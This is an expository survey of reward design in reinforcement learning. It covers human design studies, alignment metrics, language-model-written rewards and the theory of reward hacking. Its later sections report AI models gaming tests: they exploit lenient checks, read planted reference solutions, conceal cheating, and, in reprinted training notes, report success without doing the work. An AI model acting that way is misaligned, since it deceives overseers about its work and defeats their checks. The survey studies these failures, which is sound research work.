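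The rankings of reward functions under discount factors of γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99 had a correlation of only 0.07. One reward function gave −1 whenever the creature was hungry or thirsty and 0.1 when it was neither. With this reward, the creature was not hungry for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps when γ was 0.8, but for only about 13,000 when γ was 0.99.

Changing the discount factor γ can change which policy is best, so some change in how rewards rank is unsurprising. But the learning rate has no effect on the goal, and rankings for two learning rates had a correlation of only 0.11. In a comparison of four learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by people, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. A reward's success with one algorithm is therefore weak evidence that it will work well with another, at least in this small world.

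Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward for the creature in a one-hour session. All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, which gives a point for each step the creature isn't hungry, but 97% of the participants still added hints to their rewards.

When food and water were in neighbouring corners of the grid, 25 of the 30 final rewards had a best policy that did as well as the right one. When food and water were in opposite corners, only 14 did. The most common cause was a habit of rating how good each state is without thinking about how the ratings add up. One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. The resulting reward was:

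| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each reward looks sensible on its own. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart. A creature that reaches the food without getting thirsty earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points on the way. It can then eat for about ten steps before thirst returns, which earns 10 points, but it loses 9 on the way back. The trip earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps, while drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4.

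The study also found overfitting. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test is demanding, since a participant could fail it by choosing the best reward for the algorithm she was using. The errors in the best policy are more worrying because changing the algorithm can't fix them.

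Knox and colleagues consider some trial and error legitimate. A designer can tune hints that she keeps separate from the goal, and she can change the goal itself if she realizes from watching the agent that she misunderstood what she wanted.

### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

Watching a trained agent is a slow way to test a reward. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) also point out that bad behaviour may mean either that the reward is wrong or that the algorithm failed to optimise it. They propose measuring the distance between two reward functions directly, without training an agent, but a designer writing a new reward has no correct one to compare it with. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* adds that their method needs rewards for transitions that may be impossible in the environment.

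Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in 2025 to avoid the need for a correct reward. A person compares pairs of runs, or of lotteries over runs, and says which is better. The designer then checks how the written reward ranks the same pairs. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau:

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. Without ties, the formula is (P − Q)/(P + Q).

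The driving reward gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If a person ranks the three outcomes in that order, the reward matches their ranking on all three pairs, and the coefficient is 1. A fourth option is a car that arrives nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. If the person ranks this option just below staying parked, the reward matches their ranking on five of the six pairs, and the coefficient falls to (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Comparing only outcomes that are certain would not reveal this disagreement about risk.

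In the first user study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of finished reward functions for the hungry and thirsty creature. They were 41% more successful at picking reward functions that led to good policies when they could see the coefficient, and nine of them preferred having it.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. The reward had to match the preferences of an expert who had compared video clips of landings. All the practitioners could see the return that their current weights gave each clip, but only six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient. Agents trained on the rewards from those six practitioners landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

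The groups were small and the results varied widely within them, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, the single summary number helped, even though both groups could see which pairs their weights got wrong. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times. Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, so that the reward is learned from preferences instead of tuned by hand.

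A high coefficient shows only that the reward matches the person's preferences among the runs they compared. If none of those runs includes a car going round in circles to collect a bonus, the coefficient can be high even if the reward favours that behaviour.

### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models to write and revise reward functions in place of human designers. Eureka, an influential early system by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues, gives a language model a description of the task and the environment's code, and the model writes several candidate rewards as short programs. Eureka trains an agent on each, keeps the reward whose agent did best, and gives the model a record of how the value of each term in that reward changed during training. The model then writes a revised set of candidates.

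*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of this process on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and all of them ran without errors. The agent trained on the best one succeeded 89% of the time, and the agent trained on the worst never succeeded. A reward function that runs may therefore still not be useful, and the result depends heavily on how the system chooses among the candidates.

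Eureka chooses between reward functions using the benchmark's own score, which is available only if someone has already written a performance measure. RDA, a newer system, uses a model that can interpret images to rate frames from a video of the agent. CARD saves training time by first checking whether a new reward ranks earlier successful runs above failed ones. This check is similar to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward with a person's choices.

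The 2026 comparison tested six published methods, with equal amounts of training, on simulated walking, manipulation and patient care tasks. REvolve, which evolves several populations of reward functions, did best on three of the four task groups, and the other five methods showed few consistent differences. Later rounds of revision added little, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights in a sum and seldom changed its terms.

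The researchers also tested 30 features of such systems one at a time. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that scored highest on its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- judging candidates by success at the task
- showing the model its last four exchanges

A system that combined a few simple features and had no access to the benchmark score did better than every published method except REvolve. A second version, which differed only in using the benchmark's reward to choose among candidates, beat REvolve too.

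These rankings are only as reliable as the scores they are based on. Two of the researchers watched the trained agents and rated how well they had done the task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark's scores for simple manipulation (0.78) but poorly for care tasks (0.36). A video of a robot scratching a patient's arm does not show how hard the robot is pressing, which is also a problem for models that judge rewards from video. Some agents with high scores also behaved in ways that nobody wanted.

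Wang and colleagues found two main patterns in why a language model's first attempt at a reward function often fails. In the first, which they call reward flooding, small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for success. One program gave the agent 0.02 for each step forward in the 8 × 8 key-and-door task, so fifty steps earned as much as a reward of 1 for success. The agent walked in circles and finished the task only about 5% of the time. In the second, the language model misinterprets the environment's code, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions.

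They then let the language model debug its own rewards. After a short training run, a program checks for warning signs, such as a high return with few successes, and the model uses them to revise the reward, up to three times. The table shows average success rates on two tasks, including results when the model received less help.

| Method | Key and door, 8 × 8 | Key and corridor |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 2.3% | 11.7% |
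| Hand-written hints | 100% | 29.2% |
| Language model, first attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using success rates and returns only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Also with a general list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Also with warnings about the current reward | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The largest improvement on the corridor task came from the general list of mistakes, and the further gain from specific warnings was too uncertain to confirm. Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison using three language models, in which the first prompt already contained the list and a full description of the environment. None of the six differences between first attempts and revised rewards remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. With the full description, the misunderstandings of the code also disappeared. A good first prompt may therefore provide much of the benefit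 of repeated debugging.

The warnings can also mislead the model. One of them appears when the return is high but successes are few. In a small test with three runs per condition, removing this warning raised success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%, apparently because false alarms had led the model to rewrite rewards that were working.

The best candidate reward can also change during training. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, copied a partly trained agent several times, trained each copy briefly on a different reward, and compared the results. While the agent was still weak, the rankings were unreliable or favoured a dense reward that helped it get started. Later, they favoured a reward closer to the actual task.

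This suggests starting with one reward and then switching to another. In a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, a short warm-up on the dense reward raised the average peak success rate from 0.215 to 0.389, while a warm-up twice as long raised it only to 0.233. When language models wrote the rewards, the short warm-up helped one set of candidates a lot and another only a little, so no single schedule suited them all. Starting with an easier reward resembles what Knox and colleagues recommend for crash penalties. If the designer later removes the easier reward, it can do no lasting harm to the objective, although the agent may keep habits learned from it.

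### Starting from objectives instead of code

All these methods involve revising a reward after seeing what an agent does with it. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to get the reward right before any training.

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) begin by listing everything the designer wants and asking why each item matters. Someone planning a car journey may want to avoid traffic and roadworks only because this saves time, and to avoid tolls and choose efficient routes only because this saves money. The designer keeps asking why until she reaches the things she wants for their own sake, and then chooses a measure for each, such as the trip's duration in seconds and its cost in dollars.

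To remove duplicates, Shi and Knox next draw a diagram of which measurements cause which others. A measurement is covered if the designer includes it in the reward or if all of its causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the cheapest set of measurements that covers everything she cares about.

The designer sets the weights by answering questions about hypothetical outcomes. Suppose she values a minute at between 0 and 60 cents. If she would pay 6 dollars to save 20 minutes, a minute is worth at least 30 cents to her, which rules out half the range. Ten answers that each halve the range narrow it to less than a tenth of a cent. When the reward function has more terms, each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms.

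This proposal is formal, includes no experiments, and assumes that the designer knows the causes and answers consistently. Its second step replaces an outcome with its causes, which means rewarding the agent for how it gets a result. Russell and Norvig advise against this. The substitution is safe only if the causes fully determine the outcome and still do so once an agent is trying to maximise the reward. Good measurements are also hard to find. Shi and Knox suggest using peak acceleration to measure collisions, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a child would score badly on it.

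Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, built and tested a similar system called EARS, designed for tasks where trial runs are expensive or dangerous, such as giving insulin to a patient. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable terms. EARS then creates imaginary runs by choosing a plausible total for each term. A person or another language model compares pairs of these runs, and EARS finds weights for the terms that fit these judgments.

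The researchers tested EARS on simulations of pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, with two target rewards for each. They used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare each new reward with the target on 500 real runs. For an insulin target that put the patient's health first, a language model writing the reward directly scored 0.16 without a description of the objective, 0.27 with a realistic description and 0.21 with an extremely detailed one. The uncertainty in these figures is larger than the differences between them, so there is no sign that the extra detail helped. EARS reached 0.85 when a language model used the realistic description to compare imaginary runs.

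EARS did not always beat direct prompting. For a traffic reward that balanced speed against safe distances, EARS scored −0.03 with the realistic description, while direct prompting scored 0.27. EARS also added little where direct prompting already did well.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the target rewards or language models to make the comparisons, so nobody yet knows how well people would make them. An imaginary run may combine totals that could never occur together, such as very few infections and no restrictions during a severe outbreak. A person may find it hard to say how much better or worse such a run would be than a possible one.

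## High reward without the intended result

However a designer writes a reward, the proxy reward that the agent receives usually differs from the designer's intended objective. Early in training, an agent that earns more proxy reward often does better on the intended objective too. Later, it can start to do worse on that objective while its proxy reward keeps rising. This is called reward hacking, and the dirt-dumping vacuum robot was a simple example.

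### How a useful proxy becomes harmful

Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between speed (x) and care (y). The intended objective is √x + √y, so each extra unit of speed or care adds less than the one before. Speed is easy to measure and care is not, so the designer uses √x as the proxy.

| Speed, care | Proxy | Intended objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3, 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
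| 5, 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9, 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10, 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Up to an even split, more speed raises both scores. Beyond that, moving from (5, 5) to (10, 0) raises the proxy from 2.24 to 3.16 but lowers the intended objective from 4.47 to 3.16. The last unit shifted to speed accounts for most of that loss, raising the proxy by 0.16 and lowering the intended objective by 0.84. A designer who checked the agent only during the first half of this process would conclude that the proxy works. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

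*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about rewards that omit something a person cares about. In its model, the person cares about several features of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the agent's reward counts only some of them. If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could reduce an omitted feature a little further, use the freed resources for a rewarded one and get a higher reward.

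They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The intended objective is the sum of these four features. Their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero and that the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four equal 5. But the reward is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

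Leaving a feature out of the reward is not always harmful. If the intended objective were x + ½y, putting all ten units into speed would still be the best plan. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when returns diminish. Second, an omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. In the example of speed and care, the intended objective never drops below 3.16 because care cannot fall below zero. If careless work could also destroy things of value, the loss could be much greater.

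The theorem also assumes that every feature competes for the same resources. An agent has no reason to sacrifice a feature that takes no resources to keep, even if the reward omits it.

### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

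J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

That is, π′ is better than π under one reward and worse under the other. The even split and the all-speed plan are such a pair. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and an agent can never increase its proxy reward by switching to a policy that does worse on the intended objective. Rewards can still be unhackable if two policies are equal under one reward but not under the other.

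Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If she rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room. If she rewards only the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the attic is worth 1 point to her and the other two rooms together are worth 2.

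A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together (2.5 points) above the kitchen alone.

Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can choose at random. Suppose the owner values all three rooms equally but rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom. One policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, so its proxy return and intended return are both 0.5. Another policy always cleans only the kitchen, for a proxy return of 0 and an intended return of 1. The policy with the higher proxy return therefore has the lower intended return.

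Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every finite environment, a proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if it ranks policies exactly as the intended reward does. The one exception is a trivial reward, which gives every policy the same return and so provides no guidance.

The proof relies on the linearity of expected return, which also limits how a single reward can combine several objectives. Suppose policies A and B have the same proxy return, but A has a higher return under the intended objective. Shifting B very slightly towards a policy with a higher proxy return raises B's proxy return above A's, while A's intended return remains higher. If no policy has a higher proxy return, shifting A slightly towards a policy with a lower one has the same effect.

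Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds even among only the policies that are close to the best for the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic. But for any finite list of policies that don't all behave identically, there is a useful proxy that is unhackable without giving the same ranking.

A hackable reward does not always lead to hacking, so the theorem does not show that every imperfect reward is dangerous. A reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank a single pair of policies in opposite order, even if training would never produce either policy. The definition also treats a low proxy reward for a good outcome the same as a high proxy reward for a bad one. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot could in principle earn a low proxy reward by solving climate change instead, which is no cause for concern. The definition also leaves out how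 much true reward is lost. The robot with the reward for two rooms will normally learn to clean both, which gives its owner at least 2 of the 3 points.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues that a better one needs a test of whether the proxy was reasonable and a threshold for bad results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting definition. The proxy must be correlated with the intended reward under some reference policy, such as the one in use before training. The proxy is hackable if its best policy has a lower intended return than the reference policy.

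For a reference robot that cleans each room half the time, the intended return is 1.5. Rewarding two rooms leads to an intended return of at least 2, so this definition does not count that reward as hackable. If the owner rewards only the attic and the robot learns to clean nothing else, the intended return is 1, which is below 1.5, so that reward does count as hackable. This definition is closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking, but it depends on the choice of reference policy, and a policy that performs poorly makes almost any result acceptable.

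### Flawed scores and loopholes

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, 16 of them told for the first time by the researchers involved. They divide reward hacking into two overlapping types. In the first, the agent exploits a flawed score while following the rules. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but a bug or missing restriction in the environment lets the agent avoid the challenge.

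The best-known flawed score comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to maximise the game's own score, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each circle so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

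The loop resembles the one the simulated bicycle learned, except that nobody had added the points as a hint for the agent. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle on a course with the targets elsewhere or without the lagoon. Reading the reward function alone would therefore not have revealed the problem.

More recently, Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a long adventure game in which useful rewards are rare. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent whenever the screen looked sufficiently different from all the screens it had already seen. The agent quickly left the starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and people kept combining into new screens. Watching them earned more reward than travelling to the next town. Whidden solved the problem by requiring a bigger difference before a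 screen counted as new.

Both types have occurred in the strategy game StarCraft II. In one case, researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that recovered over time. The agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage the shields again. In other experiments, which did not reward damage, the agents learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought well, so the rewards went up. The researchers closed this loophole by changing how the boundary worked. They could also have penalised the agents for leaving, in which case Dharna and colleagues would have classed the problem as a flawed score.

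Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained agents to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the 1987 dungeon game NetHack. They added rewards based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier ones, but it did so without leaving the first level. It hunted for a particular mould and ate it, which made its character hallucinate. Monsters then appeared to change shape at random, and eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success counted a hallucinated Oracle as the real one.

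The table lists some other cases from the collection.

| Intended task | What happened instead | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Win NetHack, with the game's score as reward | Agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points | Flawed score |
| Grasp an object while a person judges from a video | The robot put its hand between the camera and the object | Flawed score |
| Find opponents in a simulated playground | Agents used a quirk of the physics to ride a box over to the opponents' shelter | Loophole |
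| Dodge fireballs in a learned simulation of the game Doom | The agent moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing | Loophole |
| Evolve a circuit that produces a steady signal | The circuit picked up radio waves from nearby computers | Loophole |

The collection shows that reward hacking occurs across many learning methods and kinds of task. It can't show how common the problem is, because Dharna and colleagues chose surprising cases and did not count the projects in which nothing went wrong.

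### Sudden failures in larger networks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. Each proxy has one of three kinds of error. Some include the right terms but give one too little weight. Others replace one concept with another, for example using average speed instead of commuting time. The rest measure the right thing in too small an area, for example by monitoring traffic only near a junction.

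Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, with the largest at least a hundred times the size of the smallest, and scored them on the intended objective. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, but for five of the nine proxies they did worse on the intended objective. This happened with one of the four proxies that had wrong weights, three of the four that substituted a different concept, and the one that covered too small an area.

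For four of these five proxies, the drop was sudden. In one traffic simulation, cars had to merge onto a highway, and the agent controlled some of them. The intended objective was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge while only slightly delaying the other cars. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

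Suppose nine cars are on the highway and a tenth is waiting to merge. If it merges, all ten travel at 25 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine can travel at 30, and the proxy, average speed, rises to 9 × 30/10 = 27, even though the tenth driver never gets to work.

Such a change is hard to predict from a trend because the larger network adopts a different strategy rather than a slightly more extreme version of the old one. The correlation between proxy reward and the intended objective was also a poor warning sign. In most of the cases, runs with more proxy reward tended to do better on the intended objective, even when the trained agent was hacking.

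Besides the effect of network size, Pan and colleagues found that intended scores were lower with longer training in Riverraid and with finer control of the cars, and slightly lower with more accurate information about infections.

The count of five failures depends on which objectives Pan and colleagues treated as intended. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the intended objective was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which raised the total cost. Many patients would consider that a success. The traffic result is a more convincing example of failure, since hardly anyone wants a higher average speed that leaves some drivers stuck.

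Greater ability did not always lead to hacking. When the proxy in Riverraid rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and also scored more game points, the intended objective. Some agents, though, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

### Language models and rewards for passing tests

Much recent work on reward hacking concerns language models that learn from checkable rewards. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests.

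This training fits the usual MDP. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The state is the problem plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is zero for every token except the last, when the program checks the answer. For an answer of T tokens without discounting, the return is

G = 0 + 0 + … + R_T = R_T

The return is the single score given at the end, so it is the same whether rewards are summed from the first token or the last. If the model can also run commands on a computer, the state includes the computer's files, but the score still comes only at the end.

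A common training method has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each score with the average. If two of eight attempts pass the tests, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above average and each failing one is 0.25 below. Training then makes every token in the passing attempts more likely and every token in the failing ones less likely. If one of the two passing attempts solved the problem and the other only produced the outputs the tests check, training reinforces both equally.

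For hard problems from programming contests, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a reward that combines the result of at most ten tests with a score for the format of the model's reasoning. Ten tests can cover only a tiny share of the inputs a program might receive, so passing them is a proxy for correctness.

Apart from weak tests, there is a problem with what the tests examine. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests for software tasks usually check only the final state of the code. They can't show whether the model worked out the repair or found a copy of the original one, and they are no use if the model has altered them. A correct final program can earn its reward in a way the designer did not want, because the reward doesn't take into account how the model got its result.

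*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured how weak such tests are, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Language models tried to write code changes that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%.

A change that behaves differently is not necessarily wrong, because a problem may have more than one good solution. But the audit also found that 134 systems already tested on the benchmark had a pass rate 28.6 percentage points higher on the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Random groups of tasks with similar difficulty and solution length almost never produced such a large gap. This suggests that lenient tests inflate published scores, whether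 or not the systems were trying to exploit them.

A language model, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, may write down its reasons for taking a shortcut. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reprints notes that OpenAI models wrote during training. In one, a model that is running out of time writes that the tests check very little and that it will report success without doing the work. In another, a model concludes that "this hack can satisfy the test". These models had a description of the real task and still chose to satisfy the tests.

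### How often language models hack

Reward hacking is difficult to measure because a run that succeeds by hacking looks like a real success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used two methods to find hacking in runs by OpenAI's o3 model (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). On open-ended research tasks, its staff inspected runs with unusually high scores. They then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed. On pass-or-fail tasks, METR used another language model to search for suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms.

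Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoided this problem by planting an opportunity to cheat. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to 89 tasks in which a model works on a computer through typed commands. Software recorded any access to these files. Five models attempted each task without a warning and with each of four warnings. The table shows the share of runs in which the model opened or changed the planted files.

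| Model | No warning | General warning | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

The general warning was that there might be an unintended way to solve the task, which the model should avoid. This warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini's rate went up. In one run, Gemini evaluated whether using the reference solution was an exploit and classified it as valid problem-solving.

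The rates without a warning are harder to interpret because a note in the folder described the files as material for checking the benchmark but did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. Some people would call reading the solution a reasonable use of what was on the computer. The rates with the general warning are better evidence of hacking because the model had been told to avoid shortcuts. All the rates leave out any cheating that did not involve the planted files.

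Roth and colleagues also tried four of the models, all except Gemini, on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an honest solution can't pass, the models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, which also tests coding agents for hacking, they hacked at most 2%. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four in the experiment with the planted folder but least often on ImpossibleBench. One can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage without knowing what opportunities it had to hack.

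*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that have no honest solution.

| Task and instructions | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction about hacking | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding, told not to hack | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer, neutral instruction | 13.3% | 24.0% |
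| Using a computer, told not to hack | 3.8% | 31.6% |

These rates show what a model does when honest work cannot earn the reward. They are probably higher than in ordinary use, where most tasks have a solution.

METR assessed agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. METR later found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of cheating of any publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done.

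This much cheating makes it hard to tell how capable the model is. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete about half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

### Whether more capable models hack more

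More capable agents are better at finding exploits. Sonnet 5.5 found weaknesses in more than twice as many tasks as Sonnet 4. In NetHack, earlier agents had never found the hallucination trick, and the researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored the game more effectively. An environment that seems safe with today's agents may have loopholes that later agents will find.

However, the audit of software tasks instructed the models to look for exploits, so its results do not show how often they would use one during normal work. Claude Mythos Preview hacked less than earlier Claude models on both kinds of impossible task, while GPT-5.6 Sol set METR's record for cheating. The models in each comparison differ in training as well as capability, so neither comparison isolates the effect of capability.

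Greater ability could also reduce hacking. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for passing the tests, an honest attempt passes with probability p, and a shortcut passes with probability q. An agent that maximises this reward takes the shortcut when q is greater than p. It cheats if p is 0.2 and q is 0.6, but makes an honest attempt if further training raises p to 0.9 and q to 0.8. On a harder task, the same training might raise p only from 0.01 to 0.05 while raising q from 0 to 0.7, and the agent would start to cheat.

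Results from Minecraft, a game of building and exploration, fit this account. OpenAI researchers rewarded an agent for obtaining a series of items, each needed to make later ones. Because of a glitch, an item could appear in the agent's inventory without the agent having made it, and the agent still received the reward. One agent learned to collect these phantom items and never made progress, since it couldn't use them. Another agent, which was better at making basic tools because it had received extra training on the opening minutes of human games, did not learn to collect them. It could earn more from the advanced items, which required real tools.

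The models that Roth and colleagues tested likewise hacked more on tasks that took longer to solve. A more capable model might therefore hack less on a fixed set of tasks, simply because more of them are easy for it. But developers keep giving their models harder tasks, and tests for those tasks are also harder to write. Anthropic has said that reducing reward hacking during reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance, even though its own tests had shown lower rates for a newer model.

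## Acting on a written reward that may be wrong

Designers rarely write a perfect reward, so an agent that maximises the written one will sometimes do damage. The agent can instead keep the written reward but rely on it less. It can treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, stay close to behaviour that people already accept, discount rewards that look unreliable, or subtract a penalty for disturbing its surroundings. Each approach still depends on the designer to get something right, and each can reduce performance.

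### Treating the reward as evidence

Suppose a designer builds a robot to reach a target across dirt paths and grass. She rewards it for getting there quickly and for staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava. She never considered lava, so her reward includes no penalty for it, and a robot that maximises that reward may drive straight through.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot should interpret the reward in the light of the environment she wrote it for. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, whereas here the evidence is the written reward itself. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If w̃ stands for the written weights and w∗ for the intended ones, then

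P(w̃ | w∗) ∝ exp( β E[ w∗ · φ(ξ) ] )

Here ξ is a run the robot would produce in the original environment by following w̃. φ(ξ) lists the run's features, such as the number of steps on grass, and w∗ · φ(ξ) is the run's intended reward. A high β means the designer rarely makes mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w∗.

Suppose the designer can write only two rewards, one with a penalty for grass and one without, and β is 1. If she cares about grass, the run produced by the reward with the penalty is worth 8 to her and the other run is worth 5, so she writes the penalty with probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁵), or 95%. If she doesn't care, the runs are worth 8 and 9, because crossing the lawn is quicker, and she writes the penalty with probability 27%. A robot that initially thought both cases equally likely and then received the reward with the penalty should be 78% confident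 that she cares about grass.

The written reward leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before. The original environment contained no lava, so rewards that penalise it and rewards that favour it would have led to the same behaviour there.

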